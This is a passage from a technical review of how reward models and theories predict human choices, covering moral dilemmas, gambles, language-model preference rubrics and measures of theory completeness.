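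They also gave the six contrasts to the network as extra inputs. This helped with small samples but made no visible difference with large ones, which suggests that the network had already learned the contrasts when it had enough data. An automatic search through all two-way and three-way interactions of the original features did only a little better than the 22-weight model. The search could not detect that one side is all human and the other all animal, because that takes an interaction among up to twenty variables.

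Both models used the same variables, so the simple model had the wrong functional form, one of the three faults described earlier. The hand-made contrasts corrected this.

### Testing the features on new players

Agrawal and colleagues chose the features after looking at the errors, so some could have reflected chance patterns in the data. They therefore picked three effects, registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks.

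The first effect came from round 2, where the model needed an exception for criminals. Participants chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal 11% to 28% less often than the others, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

The second effect violates the assumption that values add up. Suppose a player chooses between a girl and an old woman, and then chooses again after an adult woman has joined each side. In a weighted sum, the two added women cancel out, so the player should make the same choice both times. Agrawal and colleagues predicted a difference only when the girl's side was crossing illegally, because players excuse a child who is alone but not one who is with an adult. They found three of the four differences they expected, and no significant difference in seven of the eight cases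 where they expected none.

The last effect concerned crossings without a signal. Players treated the missing signal as halfway between legal and illegal crossing when the car was heading for the person they valued more, and almost like illegal crossing when the car was heading for the person they valued less. All eight predictions held.

These results make it unlikely that the three features were accidents. But the participants played the same game with the same drawings, so the experiments can't show whether the features would predict judgements about real cars. Most of the features added over the four rounds were not tested in experiments like these.

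### Choices between gambles

Most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing $100. Psychologists and economists have studied such choices for decades, so they have good theories to compare with a neural network. They usually try to predict from the payoffs and probabilities what share of people will pick each of two gambles.

One of the most accurate theories is BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. A simulated person compares the gambles' expected values, adds the results of a few imagined draws and some random error, and chooses the gamble with the highest total. Some of the imagined draws are biased, because people tend to expect the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, care mainly about whether they win or lose, and avoid options they may immediately regret. BEAST averages the choices of 4,000 simulated people who differ in six traits. The only parameters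 fitted to data are the upper limits of these traits, so estimation variance is low.

A public competition in 2015 tested predictions of choices in new problems, with 90 problems for training. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) compares various methods on this test. The last column of the table is the square root of the error, in percentage points.

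| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, payoffs and probabilities only | 0.0739 | 27 points |
| Random forest, payoffs and probabilities only | 0.0613 | 25 points |
| BEAST | 0.0099 | 10 points |
| Random forest with features taken from BEAST | 0.0087 | 9 points |
| Ensemble that also uses BEAST's predictions | 0.0070 | 8 points |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) interpreted the theory's success in terms of the trade-off between bias and variance, because 90 problems are very few for a flexible method with eleven inputs. They expected flexible methods to catch up as the data grew.

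*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 2018 competition with 210 training problems and 60 test problems. It scored each model by how many people one would have to observe in a problem before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner, with a score of 23.7, used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, and included BEAST's components and predictions among its features. A version of BEAST without any machine learning came second with 22.7, and the only one of the 20 entries that used no behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2. The ranking at the top is uncertain because 14 entries were not significantly worse than the winner, but the entry without theory was significantly worse.

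Plonsky and colleagues then removed parts of the winning feature set. Predictions got worse without BEAST's forecasts and also without the separate tendencies behind them, such as regret avoidance. The choice of theory mattered too. On gambles with stated probabilities and no feedback, a random forest scored 16.8 with BEAST's forecast and 7.6 with the forecast of the next best theory, a version of prospect theory. Hand-chosen features thus reduce the need for data only to the extent that the designer chose them well.

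### Ten thousand gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, 2021) collected people's choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They trained a series of neural networks, each with fewer restrictions than the last, and tested them on about 1,000 new problems. Each restriction corresponds to a psychological assumption, so comparing the networks shows how much bias each assumption causes.

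The most restricted network follows expected utility theory. It learns a curve u that turns a payoff x into a subjective value, and scores a gamble as Σ p·u(x), where p is the payoff's probability. The next network is based on prospect theory, in which people may also distort probabilities, so it learns a second curve π and scores the gamble as Σ π(p)·u(x). A "value-based" network drops the formula and can score a gamble in any way that depends only on that gamble. The least restricted network, which Peterson and colleagues call context-dependent, receives both gambles at once and predicts the choice directly.

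| Model | Problems in which it favours the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with two learned curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Context-dependent network | 84.8% |

Replacing prospect theory with the value-based network reduced the squared error more than adding the second curve had, and moving to the context-dependent network produced an even larger reduction. That last step matters for reward learning in general because a reward function is value-based by definition, since it scores each option separately, whatever the alternative is. If a person's liking for one option depends on what else is on offer, no reward function can predict her choices exactly, even with better learned features.

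More flexible models did better only when there were enough problems to train them. The learned curve for expected utility beat every formula that earlier researchers had proposed, but it needed a quarter of the data, about 2,500 problems. The learned pair of curves for prospect theory needed a fifth of the data. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version, did better than original prospect theory on samples the size of earlier experiments but slightly worse on the full set. BEAST beat all other models when data were scarce but fell behind the context-dependent network as more were added. Peterson and colleagues suggest that theories of choice may be as simple as they are because psychologists never had enough data to support anything more complicated.

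They then looked for a simpler model with the same accuracy. The predictions of prospect theory and the network differed most for gambles that were plainly worse than the alternative, and for pairs that set a likely loss against a very uncertain option. The resulting mixture of theories has two utility curves and two probability curves. Small networks take both gambles as input and set the weight on each curve. If one gamble is better in every respect, the model skips this calculation and predicts a fixed, learned share of choices.

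One of the learned utility curves treats gains and losses alike, while the other gives losses more weight. The mixture predicted new problems about as well as the context-dependent network and needed less data. A more general model, in which the utility and probability curves could depend on every detail of both gambles, did no better than the simpler models, probably because it had twice as many parameters as the context-dependent network. Like the extra features for the Moral Machine, the mixture came from studying where a simple model's predictions differed from a network's.

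### Starting a network from a theory

Bourgin and colleagues used a theory without translating it into features. They sampled about 100,000 gamble problems, calculated BEAST's prediction for each and trained a network to reproduce them. This requires no human participants, so the training set can be as large as one likes. They then trained the same network on real choices with a learning rate a thousand times smaller, so that it departed from BEAST only gradually. They call the pretrained network a cognitive model prior. The method resembles the residual reward models of Cao and colleagues, which start from a designer's formula instead of a theory.

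On the 2015 competition data, this pretraining reduced the error of a network given only payoffs and probabilities to 0.0053, about half that of BEAST. On the 2018 data, the pretrained network's error was 0.0048, compared with 0.0070 for an updated BEAST and 0.0057 for the competition winner.

Bourgin and colleagues tested whether the benefit of pretraining lasts as training data grows, using choices13k, an online dataset of about 243,000 judgements on 13,006 problems. They trained networks with and without pretraining on between 1% and 100% of the training problems. With 1%, or roughly 100 problems, the error was 0.016 with pretraining and 0.039 without. The pretrained network's advantage fell to 0.0009 with a quarter of the data and 0.0003 with half. With all the data, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.00945 with pretraining and 0.00947 without. A pretrained network trained on about 400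 problems predicted better than a random forest trained on all 10,000 or so.

Pretraining therefore greatly reduces the amount of data the network needs to overtake the theory. The pretrained network was already ahead of BEAST at 90 problems, while the network without pretraining was far behind at that point and ahead only in datasets with thousands. Most of the pretrained network's accuracy at 90 problems still comes from the theory, since the real choices only adjust a network that begins as a copy of BEAST. The final errors were the same with and without pretraining, so the prior reduced the data needed but not the final error. The method requires a theory that can make a prediction for any generated problem, which a robot designer with two distance measurements does not have.

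*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tries the same approach for gambles described in words. It first trains a model on 20,000 numerical problems labelled by BEAST, then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of human choices.

### Does the advantage carry over to other people?

In all these comparisons, the training and test choices came from the same experiment, so a network may gain its advantage partly by learning how that experiment's participants behaved. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested this by training models on laboratory choices and evaluating them on the online choices in choices13k, and vice versa. The laboratory participants came from two Israeli universities, and the online participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk. The table gives mean squared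 errors multiplied by 100.

| Model | 2015 laboratory test | 2018 laboratory test | Online test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Pretrained network, laboratory choices | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Pretrained network, online choices | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Network trained only on online choices | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |

The networks did well on new problems from their own dataset and much worse on problems from the other one. On both laboratory tests, the theory, BEAST, predicted the students' choices better than every model trained on the online data, although that data covered about a hundred times as many problems. BEAST had an advantage because its developers had fitted it to laboratory choices.

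Thomas and colleagues then asked which gambles caused the difference. It was clearest when one gamble dominated the other, meaning that it offered at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. In nearly all such problems, the better gamble received 84% to 100% of choices in the laboratory and 62% to 97% online. More generally, whenever one gamble was clearly better, online choices were closer to an even split than laboratory choices.

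This looks like carelessness, so they added it to the network trained on laboratory choices. In their model, a fraction of the online workers guess, and the others choose as the students would but with their log-odds multiplied by a factor below 1, which has the same effect as lowering the rationality parameter β. The best fit had 27.6% of workers guessing and a factor of 0.62. With these values, about 76% of online workers would choose a gamble that 95% of students would choose. Fitting only these two numbers to online choices reduced the laboratory network's error on the online test from 2.77 to 1.53, which closes more than half of the gap to the networks trained on online choices.

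The objection is stronger against some of the 2021 results than others. Noise of this kind pulls every share towards 50% but never past it, so it can't explain differences in how often a model predicts the majority's choice, such as the rise from 81.4% to 84.8%. The objection applies more to comparisons based on squared error, especially those involving BEAST, whose predictions for dominated gambles are too confident to fit careless participants. It also applies to the mixture of theories, because that model learns a fixed share for dominated gambles from the online data.

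The transfer test was also harder for the context-dependent network than the original tests. Thomas and colleagues tested all models on problems with hidden probabilities or without feedback. Peterson and colleagues had excluded these problems, and the network has no inputs for these conditions. Peterson and colleagues had repeated their main analysis on 1,000 problems with new participants, but these participants were also online. Thomas and colleagues don't claim that laboratory choices are the true ones, and they cite attention checks that students failed more often than online workers did.

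In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), a revised version of the competition paper, Plonsky and colleagues report that gradient boosting with BEAST's features outperforms deep networks on large datasets too, and that it generalises well from one experimental setting to another. Four of the 2021 study's five authors also co-wrote this paper. So theory on its own fell behind at nearly 10,000 problems, but theory-based features inside a flexible model did not. This fits the shrinkage calculation in the crossover formula, where keeping the trusted features did no harm even when data were plentiful.

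### Strategic games and models of many experiments

Similar results have come from games in which the outcome depends on another player. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) analyses over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, played without a chance to learn from earlier rounds. A deep network again predicted people's choices better than the leading theories, and the researchers modified it to obtain an interpretable model, as before. The dataset is about the size at which the Moral Machine network had overtaken the simpler model, but it covers far fewer distinct situations.

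Other researchers train a single model on many experiments at once. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen language models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101, a text dataset of 10.7 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. They then measured the models' average negative log-likelihood on choices by new participants. Fine-tuning reduced this loss from 0.731 to 0.528 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which raised the typical probability it gave to the actual choice from 48% to 59%. A model more than twenty times larger reached only 60%. When enough weights were adjustable during fine-tuning, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched one with 70 billion.

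Each doubling of the data also helped less. When Oh and Gobet doubled the training set four times, the loss of their largest model fell by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008. This flattening could mean that the loss is approaching the noise floor, which they propose using such models to estimate. A good estimate requires a model that uses what the participant saw. When they replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders, their models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and predicted worse than chance, so the models had not simply been continuing patterns in earlier answers.

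The same models were no longer nearly equal on eighteen experiments of kinds that the training data did not include. Losses for the eight models that Oh and Gobet compare most closely ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, compared with 0.509 to 0.537 on familiar experiments, and larger models were clearly better. Only three of the fourteen models beat a 14-billion-parameter model that had never been fine-tuned on human choices. Oh and Gobet therefore trust the estimated noise floor only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

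## Preference data for language models

Companies train chatbots partly on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A designer can turn these comparisons into a reward in much the same two ways as for the robot arm. The first is to write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "follows the requested format" or "admits uncertainty". A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The second, more common way is to replace the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, then train the network on the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model.

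Pretraining makes it easier both to choose reward features by hand and to learn them. The robot's designer had to write a formula for tilt, and a network had to learn tilt from joint angles. A language model has already learned from text what an evasive or impolite answer looks like, so a designer can add a feature by describing it in a sentence, and a network that starts from pretrained weights needs far fewer comparisons than one that starts from random weights. It is therefore no longer obvious which approach needs less data.

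Written criteria have their own error because a language model's scores on them are imperfect. More comparisons don't remove this error, just as they don't remove the error in robot features taught by novices.

Some rubrics have no weights. Instead, a language model, called a judge, compares two answers using the criteria and gives a verdict. Such a rubric has no well-defined span, because the judge can weigh the criteria differently for each prompt and its verdict can depend on things the rubric doesn't list.

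### Criteria from 70 comparisons

Auto-Rubric, described in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), extracts criteria from preference data without training any network weights. For each comparison, a language model writes criteria that favour the preferred answer, and a judge applies them to the same two answers. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. The method works through the comparisons in batches of ten and keeps the criteria that differ most from one another. It stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing new.

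On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, Xie and colleagues' method stopped after 70 comparisons, or 1.5% of the data. They grouped the roughly 60 remaining criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy and compliance with the user's requirements.

They tested the result on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which cover chat, reasoning, coding and safety. The scores measure how often a model prefers the answer labelled as better. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for two language models of about the same size, each used both as a judge and as the starting point for a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model.

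| Model | Comparisons used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as judge, no criteria | 0 | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge, extracted criteria | 70 | 84.6% |
| Skywork reward model from Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, no criteria | 0 | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, extracted criteria | 70 | 61.8% |
| Skywork reward model from Llama-3.1-8B | Tens of millions | 90.9% |

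Most of the Qwen3 judge's accuracy came from Qwen3's own training, since even without criteria the judge almost matched the reward model trained from Qwen3. Adding criteria based on 70 comparisons raised its accuracy by 2.8 points, enough to beat the reward model. Xie and colleagues emphasise that it did so with about 370,000 times fewer comparisons.

The same criteria raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker judge, by a similar amount, but it still scored 29 points below the reward model trained from it. A rubric can save data only if the language model already judges answers well, whereas training on comparisons can turn a poor judge into a good reward model. The trained Llama model also outscored Qwen3-235B, which averaged 89.3% with the extracted criteria.

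How the principles are extracted seems to matter less. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that also extracts principles from preferences, brought the Qwen3-8B judge to 84.5%. A prompt written by experts brought it to 82.3%, while showing it five example comparisons lowered its average to 79.3%. All these judges need more compute than a reward model; on RewardBench 2, for instance, each verdict was a majority vote over ten attempts.

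### Does a stall mean that people have few criteria?

Xie and colleagues conclude from the early stop that a small set of criteria governs human preferences and that the remaining comparisons repeat the same principles. The stopping rule can't establish this, because it measures only how varied the criteria are, not how well they predict choices.

The method represents the meaning of each criterion as a vector. If the columns of E are the vectors for a set of n criteria, the variety of the set is its coding rate,

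C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n)),

where ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. With vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, C cannot exceed 2 however many criteria the set contains. Twenty completely unrelated criteria already reach 1.82, and 60 reach 1.94. A 61st that had nothing in common with the others would add 0.001, which is half the minimum gain that the method requires. The measure would therefore level off early even if people had hundreds of unrelated criteria. Some of the repetition was real, though. The gain turned negative in the sixth batch, which can happen only if new criteria overlap with old ones.

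Even if the criteria really do repeat, the reason may be either that people have few criteria or that the language model writing them fails to produce others that people use. New criteria would stop appearing in both cases, but the second would be misspecification bias, as with the robot that had no feature for tilt.

Some results suggest that much of what the criteria capture comes from the language model. When Xie and colleagues repeated the extraction on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers, the Qwen3-8B judge averaged 84.4%, compared with 84.6% for criteria from human preferences. If the method mainly captured the human annotators' preferences, replacing them with GPT-4 should have changed the result more, unless GPT-4's scores reflect much the same preferences. Selecting the criteria also explains only part of the gain. On RewardBench 2, criteria picked at random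 from the candidates raised the score of a larger judge, Qwen3-32B, from 75.6% to 79.1%, while the selected criteria raised it to 82.3%.

A better test would continue past the stopping point and measure whether further criteria improve predictions of new human choices.

### Generated and human-written criteria

Language models can overlook criteria they are able to apply. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on RubricBench, which has 1,147 pairs of answers and human-written criteria for each prompt. The answers' surface features often mislead judges. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge throughout, so the differences in this table come from the criteria.

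| Criteria given to the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge from the prompt alone | 59.0% |
| Selected from a learned bank | 82.8% |
| Written by people | 83.1% |

To build the bank, Sun and colleagues used about 35,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3. For each one, a language model proposed two to six criteria that the preferred answer met better than the other. The final bank holds 1,024. It predicts the choice between answers a and b to a prompt x from

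F = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ(x, a, b),

where zᵢ is the judge's verdict on criterion i, wᵢ is that criterion's overall weight and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the prompt. A small network estimates the relevance from the words in the prompt. Most relevance values are zero, and the judge sees only six criteria at a time. The result is still a weighted sum, but the weights change with the prompt.

The training also searches for missing criteria. After each fit, Sun and colleagues collect the comparisons that the fitted model gets wrong or barely right. For those prompts, a language model writes more answers that look plausible but are worse in some respect, then proposes criteria that separate them from the preferred answer. The search resembles the residual analysis of the Moral Machine data, except that it starts from the observed choices rather than a network's smoothed predictions. Accuracy fell by 5.2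 points without the focus on difficult comparisons, and by 9.3 points when the language model described good answers in general instead of the differences between two answers.

Over three rounds, the number of criteria in active use grew from 19 to 52 to 86, and accuracy on held-out comparisons rose each time. Since 86 isn't far above the roughly 60 that Auto-Rubric kept, people may have fairly few criteria. But a learner that stops as soon as its proposals become repetitive may not find the right ones.

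The bank of learned criteria matched the accuracy of the human criteria but did not simply reproduce them, since their errors fell largely on different pairs. Both were correct on 798 pairs, the bank alone on 152, the human criteria alone on 155 and neither on 42. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 33 pairs, close to the 42 observed.

Sun and colleagues found that the bank still lacked some features, even with 1,024 criteria. It had no criterion for whether an answer did what the user had asked, so when one user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, it ranked a neat list of suggestions above the rewritten text. It also had no criteria for asking a question when a request is unclear, or for checking that figures follow from the data supplied. Of its 159 criteria for code, 118 concern format, so well-presented code that doesn't work can rank above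 code that does.

The bank's selections on RubricBench raise doubts about why it does so well. Code criteria account for 32 of about 45,700 recorded selections, and science and mathematics criteria for two, yet accuracy was 83% on code and 82% on science and mathematics. General criteria and those from other areas must have decided nearly all of these pairs. A preference for answers without unrequested extras might work well on a benchmark designed around misleading surface features, even if it misses the actual fault.

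The bank helped much less on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, where it averaged 87.2% against 87.0% for the judge alone. Sun and colleagues explain that an overall impression is usually enough on these broader benchmarks. The Skywork reward model trained from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90.3% on them but only 61.0% on RubricBench, so which approach looks better depends on the benchmark.

### Criteria from a constitution

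A designer can also write the criteria before looking at any preferences. In *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues turned the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude into 329 scored items. They drafted the items with Claude Opus 4.7, then revised those that a grader scored inconsistently.

Several design rules deal with problems that also affect the robot's features. Each score has to rise steadily with the behaviour it measures, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback are separate items, and a weighted sum can then favour feedback between the two. Some behaviours can't be recognised from one answer. For example, agreement with a user may be sincere or sycophantic. To supply the missing information, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer and checks whether the verdict has changed.

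Scoring 329 items for every answer is expensive, so Gaebler and colleagues kept 89. They kept an item if its scores varied enough in at least one of four settings: political questions, harmful requests, feedback on a user's work, and job recommendations. The threshold was 0.47 bits of entropy, which is the entropy of a yes-or-no property that applies to 10% of answers. They also kept every item they planned to adjust later.

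This rule doesn't use preferences, so it can discard a criterion that seldom applies but strongly affects the choice when it does. Suppose a fault occurs in 5% of answers and has a weight of −2, so that the ranker chooses the faultless answer 88% of the time when all else is equal. The fault's entropy is only 0.29 bits. If it is unrelated to the other items, leaving it out adds about 0.38 to the squared bias b², nearly four times the value in the first worked example of the crossover formula. Gaebler and colleagues chose their items for these four settings, and a reward for general use would need a new selection.

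They then fitted the 89 weights to 800 rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best answer first, then the best of those left, and so on. Language models rather than people produced the rankings. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each read the whole constitution, ranked the answers and scored them on the items. The fitted weights therefore describe how a model applies the constitution, and do not directly measure how well 89 items can express human preferences. Because the same model produced both the scores and the rankings, the two may share its quirks.

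Gaebler and colleagues checked the rubrics' rankings against those of five neural reward models. On harmful requests, the rubrics fitted to Gemma's and Qwen's rankings agreed with the neural models about as well as those models agreed with one another. With each weight constrained to its intended sign, the rank correlations were 0.69 to 0.91. The rubric fitted to GPT-OSS's rankings agreed less, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 without that constraint. Agreement was also lower on political questions, feedback and job recommendations.

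Even the high correlations are weak evidence that the items are sufficient. Gaebler and colleagues calculated them on the same answers they had used to fit the weights. The answers to harmful requests included refusals and full compliance, which are easy to tell apart. Three of the five neural models belong to the Skywork series and could share the same faults. The low correlations are equally hard to interpret, because people did not rank these answers. Gaebler and colleagues warn that closer agreement isn't necessarily better, since neural reward models can favour sycophancy.

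Written criteria make it easier to notice such a fault. In the rubric fitted to Gemma's rankings, sycophancy had a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. After the researchers added a penalty for sycophancy, the models they trained changed their ratings of a text much less when the user claimed to like or dislike it. The positive weight doesn't prove that sycophancy itself led Gemma to rank responses higher, because a criterion's weight can also absorb the effect of a missing criterion that tends to occur with it, as with the cup's height and tilt.

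Misspecification can be useful when the preference labels are wrong. Gaebler and colleagues altered comparisons of job recommendations so that an increasing share favoured gender stereotypes. One item in the rubric measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but no item records which of them a recommendation favours. The rubric could therefore hardly learn the stereotype, and language models trained with it changed little. Language models trained with neural reward models followed the stereotypes more as the labels became more biased, including in film recommendations. The rubric would predict the altered labels less accurately, which is desirable if the designer distrusts those labels.

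Gaebler and colleagues contrast their approach with methods that start from the preferences, such as *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva and colleagues, 2026), which extracts interpretable features from preference data. They say such methods can reveal biases but don't correct them. A designer could still use the methods to find criteria that a constitution omits.

### Features from inside the language model

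Sparse autoencoders can supply reward features that people don't have to write by hand or learn from preference data. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each of a language model's internal states as a combination of a few directions from a large set. These directions often correspond to recognisable properties, such as a topic or a tone.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It counts how often each autoencoder direction is active in preferred and in rejected answers, then keeps the 128 most strongly associated with preferred answers and the 128 most strongly associated with rejected ones. The language model stays unchanged. For a new answer, the method measures how strongly the model's internal state points along each of the 256 directions, and a small network turns these measurements into a reward.

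This network was trained on about 1,000 labelled examples for each of three tasks: truthfulness, safety and resistance to attempts to provoke harmful answers. With Gemma 2 9B, it was more accurate than all four fine-tuned reward models on truthfulness and than most of them on the other two tasks. The fine-tuned models were trained on the same small datasets, which makes the comparison fairer than one between models trained on different data. The network had less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the fine-tuned models.

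The advantage fits the theory, since a model that has little to learn should do better with only 1,000 examples. But choosing the directions also uses up data. Suppose a direction is active in 10% of both preferred and rejected answers. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the difference between the two observed frequencies has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points if the answers are independent. Among 16,000 such directions, the largest difference would be around 5 points by chance alone, so some of the selected directions may be irrelevant.

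Counting each direction separately also misses directions that matter only in combination with others. If people like jokes in casual conversations and dislike them equally in serious ones, jokes may be just as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones. The small network could represent this pattern only if the selection had kept the direction for jokes. With more data, a reward model that can adjust the whole language model could learn such patterns and might outperform the selected features.

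### Networks trained on millions of comparisons

Rubrics have looked strongest when compared with older reward models. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 3,000 examples to write criteria for a given prompt and pair of answers. A large model had produced the examples by comparing answers in detail, and the researchers discarded criteria that led a judge to the wrong choice. An unmodified 8-billion-parameter judge using the generated criteria averaged 85.8% across the benchmarks RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The best of five conventional reward models had 70 billion parameters and averaged 81.4%.

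The difference came mostly from the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model detects subtle faults despite differences in style. The table combines their results with those Sun and colleagues report for a newer Skywork model.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, from Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Unmodified 8B judge with generated criteria | 90.4% | 86.8% | 81.1% |
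| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 95.4% | 84.9% |

On the hard pairs, the older Skywork model did worse than guessing, so it must have learned to prefer something that was usually absent from the better answer. The newer one started from the same language model and did better than the judge with criteria, so such a network can express the distinction and learn it from suitable comparisons.

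We can't tell exactly how much of the improvement came from the extra data, because the Skywork developers also changed how they selected and checked their comparisons. Performance also depends on more than the number of comparisons. In Xie and colleagues' results, the Skywork-V2 models trained from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had average scores nine points apart, though both used tens of millions of comparisons.

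These scores also don't show whether the learning curves have flattened. Testing that would require training the same model on progressively larger samples from one source, and the choice of benchmark would matter. The stronger of those two Skywork models scored 97.8% on RewardBench, so a flat curve there could mean only that the benchmark had become too easy. RubricBench, where Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 61.0%, would leave much more room to see an improvement.

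Finding a crossover point requires two such curves, one for a rubric and one for a network, on the same comparisons. Gaebler and colleagues came close in their experiment with gender stereotypes, where the two kinds of model learned from overlapping labels. But they varied the bias of the labels rather than their number, and the neural models received 400 job comparisons while the rubric received 200 along with the rankings from the other three settings. A cleaner experiment would fit both to growing samples of human choices and use the same language model to score the criteria and to initialise the network. Otherwise, a difference in what the two language models had learned beforehand could be mistaken for a difference between rubrics and networks.

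## Testing a feature set against held-out choices

When a reward model stops improving as comparisons accumulate, either its features leave out something the person cares about or the remaining errors come from noise in the person's choices. The learning curve is flat in both cases, but a designer with a dataset can tell them apart by estimating how well the best possible model could predict the choices. Testing whether one particular feature improves the fit takes far less data, but the designer has to think of that feature first.

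### Completeness

An accuracy of 55% would be remarkable for predicting share prices from past returns and dreadful for predicting the motion of a planet. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this contrast to argue that a model's error means little until one knows the lowest error achievable with the same information. They define completeness as

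completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best),

where E_naive is the expected error of a crude rule such as guessing at random, E_model is the error of the best-in-class version of the model, and E_best is the noise floor. They estimate these errors by tenfold cross-validation: they fit a model to nine tenths of the data, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat this until every observation has served as a test.

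When choices are nearly even, completeness is about 1 − b²/V, where b² is the bias in the crossover formula and V is the average squared true reward difference. An error in the predicted reward difference then changes the predicted probability by about a quarter as much, so squared error above the floor is about b²/16 for a misspecified model and about V/16 for a coin flip. With b² at 0.1 and V at 1, the four-feature model in the earlier example would be 90% complete.

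### Estimating the noise floor

The most direct way to estimate the floor is to ask the same question twice. If a person picks an option with probability p, two independent answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The lowest squared error any model can achieve on that question is p(1 − p), which is half as much. Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the floor, even if some questions are harder than others. If a user reverses 30% of her answers, the estimated floor is 0.15.

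The same 30% gives only a range for the best possible accuracy. The best model mispredicts 18% of her choices if all the questions are equally hard, and 30% if some are coin flips and she is certain about the rest.

A user who remembers her first answer to a repeated question will tend to give it again, which makes the floor look too low. Repeats also miss disagreement caused by anything that stays the same both times. If the cup is equally full on both occasions, her answers will agree, and the designer may look for a missing feature when the problem is that nobody recorded how full the cup was.

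Fudenberg and colleagues use table lookup instead. For each distinct item, the table predicts the average answer in the training data, or the most common answer when predicting a single choice. Table lookup assumes no functional form that could be wrong, but it needs many answers per item. That is feasible for an experiment with 50 gambles but not for a robot that rarely shows the same pair of motions twice.

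For the robot, a flexible model has to replace the table. The model's error may still be well above the lowest achievable error, so completeness measured against the model tends to be too high.

### Lotteries, games and imaginary coins

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to three kinds of behaviour. In the first dataset, 179 students stated, for each of 50 lotteries, the certain amount they considered equally good. In the second, people chose one of three actions in games they had not played before. The third contains 21,975 strings of eight coin flips that people made up, and the task is to predict the eighth flip from the first seven.

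| Task and model | Crude rule's error | Model's error | Table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Lotteries, prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games with no dominated action, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games with one clearly better action, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
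| Coin flips, model of expected reversals | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The errors for games are the share of actions predicted incorrectly, and the others are mean squared errors. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that players think different numbers of steps ahead. In these games, it always predicted the action that does best against an opponent who plays at random.

Prospect theory still has a large error, but almost no other way of using the payoffs and probabilities would reduce it. For the coin flips, the model's error is within 0.005 of the table's, but the model captures only a seventh of what can be predicted.

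Even this table is somewhat inaccurate. It has 128 rows with about 155 training answers each, and the average of 155 yes-or-no answers has a variance of about 0.0016. Subtracting that from the table's error puts the floor at about 0.2425. If so, a table built from a tenth of the data should have an error of about 0.259. Fudenberg and colleagues measured 0.2592, which is worse than guessing. With the corrected floor, the model of expected reversals is about 11% complete instead of 14%. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the table's sampling error at below 0.0001 from how much its error varied between test sets, which doesn't capture the noise in the row averages.

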